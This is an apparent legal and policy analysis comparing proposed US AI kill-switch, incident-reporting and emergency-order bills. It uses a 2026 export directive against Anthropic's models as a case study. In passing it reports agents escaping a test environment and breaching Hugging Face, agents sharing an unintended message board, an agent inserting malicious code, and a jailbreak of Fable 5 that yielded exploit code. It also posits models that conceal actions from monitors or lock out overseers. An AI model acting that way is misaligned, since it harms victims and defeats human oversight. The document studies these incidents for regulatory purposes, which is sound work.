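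### The appeal timeline

A company can ask DHS to reconsider an order and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The table shows the deadlines for an order issued at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the time Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive on its models.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Company petitions DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | 5:21 p.m., Sunday 14 June |
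| DHS decides, or refuses by staying silent | 5 days after the petition | Friday 19 June |
| Company petitions the D.C. Circuit | 60 days after the order | Tuesday 11 August |

The order stays in force while DHS reconsiders it. A lawsuit does not automatically pause it, but federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case. A company losing millions of dollars a day would ask for a suspension immediately. It probably would not have to petition DHS first, since the bill does not require companies to seek reconsideration before going to court.

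The official who issued the order also decides whether it was right, and silence on the company's petition counts as refusal. Counting silence this way partly helps the company, because DHS can't delay a court case by leaving the petition unanswered, but it also means DHS never has to respond to the company's arguments.

### The $20 million penalty

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The same maximum would apply if it failed to preserve evidence, notify users or confirm compliance. Ignoring an order for the seven days that reconsideration can take could lead to fines of up to $140 million.

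Such fines would be ruinous for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, but they might not deter the largest companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue is more than $25 billion, or about $68 million a day, so a company of that size could lose more by shutting down all its models than by paying the fine.

A court order is probably the bigger threat. DHS can ask the Attorney General to sue as soon as it believes a violation "is about to occur", and a company that disobeyed the judge's order would be in contempt of court.

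The 30-day correction period for technical defects has no exception for emergency orders, and Congress should add one.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The US government has already taken an AI model offline once, using export law. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The US and UK governments had reviewed Fable 5 before release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

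Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models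 for everyone but kept its other models available.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence for exports that carry an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia.

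Commerce calls this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public comment, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce does not publish such letters. Commerce had often used them to restrict chip exports to China, usually for particular customers, but had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

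The legal theory was also new, since Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "at least facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lieu and Moran's bill mentions appeals only by the company that receives an order, so customers would need another legal route to challenge one.

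The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including competitors' models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason, a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

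In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Commerce eased the controls on 26 June, letting Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 but leaving Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June, after 18 days, it ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded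 early access to important new models and to warn it promptly about serious bypasses.

### Whether the bill would have helped in June

Lieu argues that the June episode shows why the government needs options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The outcome supports him, because restricting one capability was enough to settle the dispute. If DHS could have ordered Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model while the company built a better filter, most customers would have lost very little.

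But the bill would not have let DHS give that order, because a bypass of a model's safeguards is not one of the four covered incidents. DHS would have only a weak argument for calling it a loss of control, on the theory that Fable 5 had written exploit code against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes context. The researchers, not the model, got around the safeguards, and Fable 5 was pursuing the goal they had given it. Their work also looks like the structured testing that the bill excludes. The reported access by a China-linked group would not have helped DHS either, since the bill does not count access by human intruders as a covered incident.

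DHS therefore could not have ordered even a brief slowdown. The graduated framework would apply on evidence of a "credible risk", but DHS cannot issue an order until an incident has happened. Until then, the company decides whether to use its controls. The broad definition of loss of control narrows this gap, because a harmless early failure can be enough for an order. The definition doesn't help when researchers discover a danger before the model has done anything wrong.

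The bill also does not change Commerce's export powers, so Commerce could issue another letter like the one in June without waiting for a covered incident or reporting to Congress. An administration could do this even when the bill's emergency orders were available. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary review of new models that President Trump established in early June.

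A better design would let DHS order mild, temporary restrictions when there is evidence of a credible risk, but order shutdowns only after an incident has occurred. Congress could then bar Commerce from using export letters to pull a model from the domestic market.

### Orders with no end date

An order would stay in force until DHS lifted it or a court struck it down. The bill sets no expiry date, requires no periodic review and gives no test for when a system is safe to restore. A company that fixed the fault three weeks after the order would have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration. It could still ask DHS to lift the order, though the bill does not require DHS to answer. If DHS refused, the company could perhaps sue on the ground that the order was no longer proportionate.

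Lieu raised this issue with Commerce in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, written with fellow Democrat Sam Liccardo and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence against it and a chance to fix the problem before the directive. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. The bill settles only the question of who would decide.

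One argument against fixing a short time limit in advance is that nobody can know how long a repair will take. Renewable orders would address this. For example, an order could lapse after 14 days unless DHS made a new finding that the danger continued. The FRONTIER Act would put time limits on its emergency orders.

### Political misuse

Some critics fear that an administration would use the power against companies it dislikes. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would be the first to hold the power and reports concern that it could become a political weapon. The headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warned that the government could shut AI down "on a whim".

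DHS would need a covered incident to issue an emergency order, and it would have to defend its finding in court. But the loss-of-control category is so broad that DHS could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer, and it could choose which developer to pursue. Proportionality would limit what DHS could order over a trivial incident, but it would not stop DHS from treating two companies with similar incidents differently.

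Critics could cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then made Anthropic the first American company to be labelled a supply-chain risk. When the export controls came in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

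The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June directive selective treatment of "a disfavored firm", since the government did not restrict other models that responded to the same technique. It warned that any later administration could use the same tool against any lab that became inconvenient. It also expects foreign governments to conclude that American models are unsafe to rely on, and then to build their own. The AI Kill Switch Act could add to that worry, because its orders would reach foreign customers too.

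The courts offer some protection, but it can be slow and uncertain. In August a federal court in California found that a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judges may be just as willing to accept a national-security argument for an emergency order.

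The best reply is that the government already has this kind of power, with fewer limits. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch advanced models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asks for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for safeguards against political favouritism.

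This is a convincing case for having a statute. Lieu and Moran's bill addresses part of it by stating a trigger and providing a route to court. To address the rest, the bill would need to require an independent technical assessment and an explanation of why DHS was treating one company differently from others with the same problem.

### Speed and procedural protection

Klaassen and Frazier call it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the kill switch under kill-switch proposals and when doing so would be justified. This bill is clear about who can act and reasonably clear about when. Its weakness is that DHS can act without hearing from the company and then, without giving a reason, refuse to reconsider.

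The sponsors can fairly answer that an emergency power has to be fast. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days, so an order issued after a five-day review would have come too late. Lieu compares the bill to the government's existing powers to recall unsafe food, toys and cars.

Food recalls show that an agency can act quickly and still offer a hearing. The Food and Drug Administration must first give a company the chance to recall a food voluntarily, and it must offer an informal hearing within two days of ordering the company to stop distributing the food. DHS could follow the same procedure and delay an order by a few hours at most.

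### Power over individual users

Another concern is that DHS could use an emergency order to cut off an individual customer by name, even over a possible breach of the company's terms of service. The bill's text allows this because an emergency order may include any of the four required controls.

Suppose one customer's AI agent hacks a business, and DHS orders the AI company to suspend 200 accounts that DHS considers likely to cause similar trouble. One of the accounts belongs to a journalist who has been using the model to investigate DHS. The journalist should receive notice of the order, but only the AI company can use the bill's appeal procedure, and it may not think one account is worth a lawsuit. The journalist could bring a constitutional claim, but that would probably take far longer.

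The power to suspend accounts is worth keeping, because the order must still be proportionate and suspending a few accounts is much less disruptive than stopping the model for everyone. Those reasons don't justify letting DHS invoke a company's terms of service, which are private rules that the company can rewrite at any time. Limiting the grounds to a covered incident or a violation of law, and letting suspended users appeal, would have little downside.

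The bill is less clear on whether DHS could have accounts suspended before any incident. It requires companies to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies, but does not expressly require them to do so on request. A company might comply anyway to stay on good terms with its regulator, which would leave no formal order to appeal.

### Critical infrastructure and CISA's capacity

In the Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argues that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rules on testing, secure design and resilience. They also imagine a rogue system that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it.

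A mechanism that can stop a widely used model is an attractive target for attackers, but the bill would add less new risk than the op-ed suggests because large AI companies can already take their models offline, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The lockout scenario is a reason to keep the mechanism beyond the model's reach, which the bill does not expressly require. The bill requires DHS to weigh disruption to infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues an order. This is probably an oversight, and a serious one, because the order is what would cause the disruption.

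CISA might also lack the staff to use the power well. This is an inference from the tasks the bill assigns to CISA without funding them. CISA would have to investigate an incident, choose a proportionate response, verify compliance and answer a petition within five days. OpenAI had full access to its own records and still took five weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach to publish a detailed account.

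CISA's experience in network defence would help with an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, and its work with power and water companies should help it judge whom a shutdown would hurt. Deciding whether a model concealed its intentions from a monitor requires different skills. Kessler told the House committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the Commerce office that assesses advanced models. DHS could ask the center for help when consulting the Secretary of Commerce, but the bill gives the center no formal role.

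## Other federal reporting rules and proposals

CISA has worked for more than four years on separate rules for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the rules are still not in force. Two other House bills would have AI companies report incidents to the Commerce Department instead. No federal law currently requires AI developers as such to report incidents.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

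Nathaniel Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on 25 June, four weeks before the Kill Switch Act. In July, LegiScan's page for the bill showed it before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with Moran as its only sponsor. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* argues that the United States has had no formal way to learn when an advanced AI system goes wrong.

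Commerce would have 180 days to decide who must report. It would set capability or other thresholds, then designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model past a threshold could also qualify. Coverage under the bill doesn't depend on a developer's revenue or on whether it offers its model to anyone, so Commerce could include internal models and developers that only publish weights. But a new model might be in use for months before Commerce designated it, unless the department designated whole classes of models in advance.

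A designated developer would have to report:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's own attempt to transfer them
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can speed up or automate AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety
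- capabilities that could help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses of any of these kinds

Commerce could add other categories by rule.

Moran's bill differs most from the Kill Switch Act in its capability categories. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can discover that its model is dangerous and have nothing to report. OpenAI's evidence in August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities would probably have been reportable under Moran's bill. So would the exploit-writing ability that Amazon researchers drew out of Anthropic's Fable 5, if Anthropic reasonably believed that the ability posed a serious risk.

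These categories are awkward to apply, however. The deadline starts when reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability is a lasting property of a model. If each new model is slightly better at finding software flaws than the last, the developer might have to report every release, or it might argue that one report covers them all. The word "unprompted" is also awkward to apply to AI research, because a model normally does research at someone's request.

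The near-miss category covers serious danger that luck or an outsider averted, but not danger that the developer's own safeguards stopped. This distinction makes sense because the first kind shows that the safeguards failed. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, for example, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and the maintainer refused it. That refusal is the kind of outside help the bill describes, though the danger may not have been serious enough to count. A nurse catching an AI system's wrong drug dose would not be a reportable near miss, because medical error is not one of the listed dangers.

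The bill also has no category for deaths or damage. If a faulty model killed 20 people without deceiving anyone or escaping control, its developer might not have to report the accident unless Commerce had added such accidents by rule. The Kill Switch Act would cover it.

Moran's bill has a much narrower exclusion for testing. It excludes misbehavior only if an evaluation designed to provoke it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI's ExploitGym test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to make agents break into Hugging Face, so the exclusion would probably not apply to the breach. It would not apply to the agents' escape to the internet during training in May either. If Commerce had designated the model and OpenAI knew by 26 May that its agents had got around the block on internet access,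 a report would have been due by 2 June.

### Seven days and limits on using the report

The developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Commerce can set a shorter period and must require faster reports where serious harm is imminent or continuing. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer must supplement it as it learns more and describe what it is doing to reduce the risk. The report must also give the date of discovery, which would let Commerce check whether it arrived on time.

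Commerce would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report of imminent or continuing danger. For less urgent matters, the bill gives Commerce 30 days to tell them, but this limit applies only to supplemental reports. This looks like a drafting error, and Congress might never hear about a less urgent initial report that needed no follow-up. The chairs of the two committees that oversee DHS are not among the ten.

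The report would be exempt from federal, state and local records requests. Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand it during a lawsuit. The same protection would cover messages and documents the developer created solely to prepare the report. If an agent damaged a customer's network, the customer could not obtain the report, but it could still obtain the agent's logs and use them to prove its case.

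This would remove much of the legal risk of reporting without giving the company immunity for what it did. Lieu and Moran could copy the provision into the Kill Switch Act with few changes.

A less clear provision bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information "to regulate" the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Read broadly, it could stop Commerce from using what it learned from a report to write a better safety rule. But an exception lets any agency use the information to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. DHS could therefore probably rely on a report that Commerce had shared to issue an emergency order, although the company would have some basis for objecting.

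The maximum fine for failing to report is $2 million a day, the same as under the Kill Switch Act, with no 30-day correction period. Commerce could subpoena witnesses and records, investigate, and require the developer to supply anything missing. It could share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The bill would not let Commerce slow or stop a model, so dealing with a danger the developer ignored would require another legal power.

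### Reports under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, H.R. 9925, and in September showed it still pending before the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The FRONTIER Act seems to have grown out of a broader proposal by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), opened with a title on governing frontier AI. Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* that the draft, released on 4 June, would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER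 Act would displace a narrower range of state laws.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report incidents if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That much computing currently costs more than the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, so the Kill Switch Act covers somewhat smaller models. But the FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for incident reports, and it covers developers that keep a model to themselves or publish its weights. It does not cover a company that only hosts or resells another developer's model. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but could not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous.

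The bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An accident that killed 30 people could therefore fall outside the harm category, although the developer might still have to report it as a loss of control.

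The bill does not define loss of control, but the ordinary meaning should include agents that break out of a test environment and enter another company's servers. The bill's exclusion for testing applies only to deception. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. A trivial case, such as an agent editing its own settings file, is much less likely to count under this bill than under the Kill Switch Act.

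The developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. This is the best wording of any of the bills because the period starts when the company has the facts, not when its lawyers accept that those facts amount to an incident. For the Hugging Face breach, the report would have been due on 30 June if the first monitoring alert was sufficient, or on 23 July if OpenAI lacked sufficient facts until it linked its agents to the intrusion. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, so a report filed on the later date would have given the government almost no new information.

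If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Because the bill presents this as an exception to the 72-hour rule, a literal reading could mean that developers report the most dangerous incidents only to law enforcement and not to Commerce. The sponsors surely did not intend this, and adding the word "also" would make clear that developers must report to both.

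The other reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review every report from a developer. Members of the public could use the same confidential channel, so an employee or outside researcher could report something a company had missed or hidden. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly report of anonymized, combined incident information. The Kill Switch Act has no similar provisions.

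### Regular reports and response plans

The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to send a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, even if no incident has occurred. They would send it at least every three months, or on another schedule agreed with Commerce. A developer is "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

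This would fill part of the gap in the Kill Switch Act for companies that use powerful models only internally. Its usefulness would depend on what the company understood. A summary at the end of June might have mentioned the unintended message board that OpenAI's agents had been using since May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know its significance.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. An independent auditor would check their compliance each year. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require a written response plan, which the Kill Switch Act does not, but it would not require developers to build a shutdown mechanism.

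Incident reports have weaker legal protection under this bill than under Moran's. The Under Secretary must limit access to staff who need it, but the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only material from a separate program of independent safety assessments. To withhold incident reports, Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and the bill neither exempts their copies from state records laws nor stops them from using a report as a lead for an investigation. A developer's lawyers would probably want every sentence of a report to be safe to publish, which would make it harder to get a frank account within 72 hours.

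A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue to collect it. After an incident, Commerce could order a new independent assessment of a "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

### Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days

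The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Commerce could act on a dangerous test result without waiting for an incident. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access.

The threshold for an imminent catastrophic risk is lower than the name implies. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. The disaster itself need not be close, so a model that creates a small but material chance of a disaster several years from now might qualify today.

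Commerce would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. It must normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first, but it can skip these steps if there is no time and it explains why in writing. A final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the risk, it must apply them in a technical assessment before making that finding.

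The table shows how long the process could take, using the date of Commerce's directive on Anthropic's models and assuming the company waited until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Step | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce serves a provisional order | None | 12 June 2026 |
| Developer applies for an expedited hearing | 10 days after service | 22 June |
| Commerce holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving the application | 22 July |
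| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner | 27 July |
| Final order issued on 26 July lapses | 90 days after issue, unless renewed | 24 October |

A company that applied on the first day could get a decision by 12 July, and the provisional order would lapse by 19 July unless a final order replaced it. Commerce must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order, and it must give the developer the information it relied on.

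Under the FRONTIER Act, each final order can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, Commerce has 14 days to answer. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the bill, asked Commerce similar questions about Anthropic's models in June. Their bill would require answers, while DHS could issue an order under the Kill Switch Act without answering such questions.

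The FRONTIER Act, however, gives companies less early access to the courts. A company that received a DHS order could go to court at once, but under the FRONTIER Act no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until Commerce had issued a final one. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the controls on Anthropic's models did, could begin and end without ordinary judicial review. If Commerce never issued a final order, the company might never get a ruling on whether the provisional one was lawful.

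An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs or weights, unless the order provided otherwise. It would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer evade it. That could include a cloud company that cooperated with the developer, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy.

Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum. But anyone who willfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years. For a company with tens of millions of dollars in daily revenue, the threat of prison for its executives is probably a stronger deterrent than either fine.

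Commerce must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and send every order to Congress within three days. At least every six months, Congress would also receive a report on the use of the power.

### The conflict over who can issue orders

The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure "the exclusive means" for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to that section of the Act. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the provision the same way.

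The Kill Switch Act would give DHS a separate power to restrict many of the same models. The bill probably lacks the express reference that the FRONTIER Act requires, because the draft on Lieu's website is nine days older than Obernolte's. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company that received a DHS order could argue that only Commerce had the authority to issue it.

DHS could argue that the FRONTIER Act's restriction does not cover its orders, because the restriction depends on the reason for an order and DHS orders require only that a covered incident has occurred. It could say that it was responding to $100 million in damage or to a hidden action, not to a catastrophic risk. That argument would work best for moderate incidents. If an agent threatened thousands of lives, catastrophic risk would obviously be a substantial part of the reason for the order, so DHS's authority would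 be weakest in the cases where the sponsors most want it.

When two statutes conflict, courts try to give effect to both, and if they cannot, they usually follow the later one. One Congress cannot stop a later one from overriding its laws. The outcome might depend on which bill the President signed last, and a company could spend the first days of an emergency arguing about it. Congress should choose one department to issue the orders, or specify that DHS may act after an incident and Commerce before one.

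The same provision would limit Commerce's ability to repeat its June directive, because an export-control letter that took a model offline over an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable. But Commerce could try to avoid the restriction by giving a different reason, such as possible use by a foreign military, and its June letter did not explain why the controls were needed.

### CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents

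The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* describes the law's duties as applying broadly across 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and finance. An operator will have to report an incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes the incident occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

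These duties do not apply yet, because CISA has not finished the rule that defines them. The law, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, gave CISA two years to propose a rule and then 18 months to issue the final version, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It then aimed for May 2026, and later for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). A lapse in DHS funding had delayed its meetings with industry.

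The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, although other organizations can do so voluntarily.

That record makes the Kill Switch Act's 90-day deadline look unrealistic. CISA had about three and a half years to write the CIRCIA rule and still missed the deadline. The AI rule would cover far fewer companies, but CISA knows much less about AI than about cybersecurity.

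CIRCIA protects reports much as Moran's bill does. The reports are exempt from records requests, litigants cannot use them as evidence, and governments cannot regulate a company based solely on information from its report. CIRCIA has no daily fine. If CISA believes an operator has failed to report, it can ask for information and, after 72 hours without an adequate reply, issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can then enforce the subpoena in court. CISA can use reports to warn other likely targets, but it cannot order an operator to shut anything down.

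Which AI incidents will count depends on the definition of a "substantial cyber incident". Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* summarizes the proposed definition as covering:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems
- serious effects on safety or on an operator's ability to keep working
- disruption of business or industrial operations
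- unauthorized access through a cloud provider, another service provider or a compromised supplier

An AI agent's intrusion into an electricity company's network could easily meet this definition, which depends more on an incident's effects than on who or what caused it. But the company, not the agent's developer, would have to report the attack. The company might report an ordinary hack without ever learning that an AI model was responsible. Hugging Face stopped and disclosed the July intrusion before it knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

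CIRCIA will also not cover incidents that do not disrupt or compromise an operator's systems. It would not require anyone to report that a model hid its actions from a monitor, resisted a shutdown instruction or turned out to be able to design a biological weapon. It would not cover harm to someone outside the covered sectors either.

The law would still be a useful complement to the Kill Switch Act. CISA could match a victim's report, filed within three days, with an AI company's report of the same attack. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form partly to help it connect related incidents. Mascellino lists new questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. If the form does not already include a question about whether an AI agent may have carried out the attack, CISA should add one.

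### Voluntary schemes and the Senate

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published on 29 September, does not appear to create an incident reporting system. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor might find an incident that a company had missed, but that alone would not oblige the company to tell the government.

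The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, would set up a voluntary program at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology for reporting flaws in AI systems. Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it in the House on 18 June. The program could collect warnings before anything went wrong. It is a reasonable way to learn about defects that people are happy to share, but a company could choose not to report an embarrassing loss of control.

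Neither of the two Senate AI safety measures that drew attention in the autumn clearly includes incident reporting. Press accounts of John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act describe a shutdown capability that companies would control. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing the other bill, so its contents could change.

### How the federal schemes compare

The table covers the three bills that would require reports about AI, as drafted, and CIRCIA.

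| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a costly model they operate and offer to others | Developers that Commerce designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical infrastructure operators |
| What they report | Interference with shutdown, serious harm, concealment, loss of control | Attempts to evade control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, near misses | Weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control, dangerous deception | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments |
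| Deadline | 15 days | 7 days, or less if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Recipient | DHS, through CISA | Commerce | Commerce and participating states; law enforcement if life is at risk | CISA |
| Protection of the report | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests; not usable as evidence against the developer | Limited access, but no specific exemption from records requests | Exempt from records requests; not usable as evidence |
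| Penalty for not reporting | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | No set fine; subpoena and court action |
| Power to restrict a model | After a covered incident, with no end date | None | For imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 or 90 days at a time | None |

If all four schemes were in force, one event could require several reports. Suppose that at noon on a Monday an AI company learns that its agent has broken into a water company's control system and hidden this from the monitoring software. People could be poisoned. The AI company would have to alert law enforcement by noon on Tuesday and probably report to the Under Secretary by noon on Thursday. It would also have to send Commerce a second report by the following Monday, or earlier under the rule for imminent danger, and send DHS a report within 15 days of the discovery. The water company would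 separately have to report to CISA within 72 hours of realizing what had happened.

A single form that went to both departments would remove most of this duplication. CISA and Commerce could agree on one without new legislation, as long as each law's protections applied to the report at both departments. That condition matters because the company's report to Commerce under Moran's bill could not be used as evidence against it, but its report to DHS about the same break-in could. A careful lawyer would therefore put as little as possible in the DHS version, and the protection in Moran's bill would lose much of its value.

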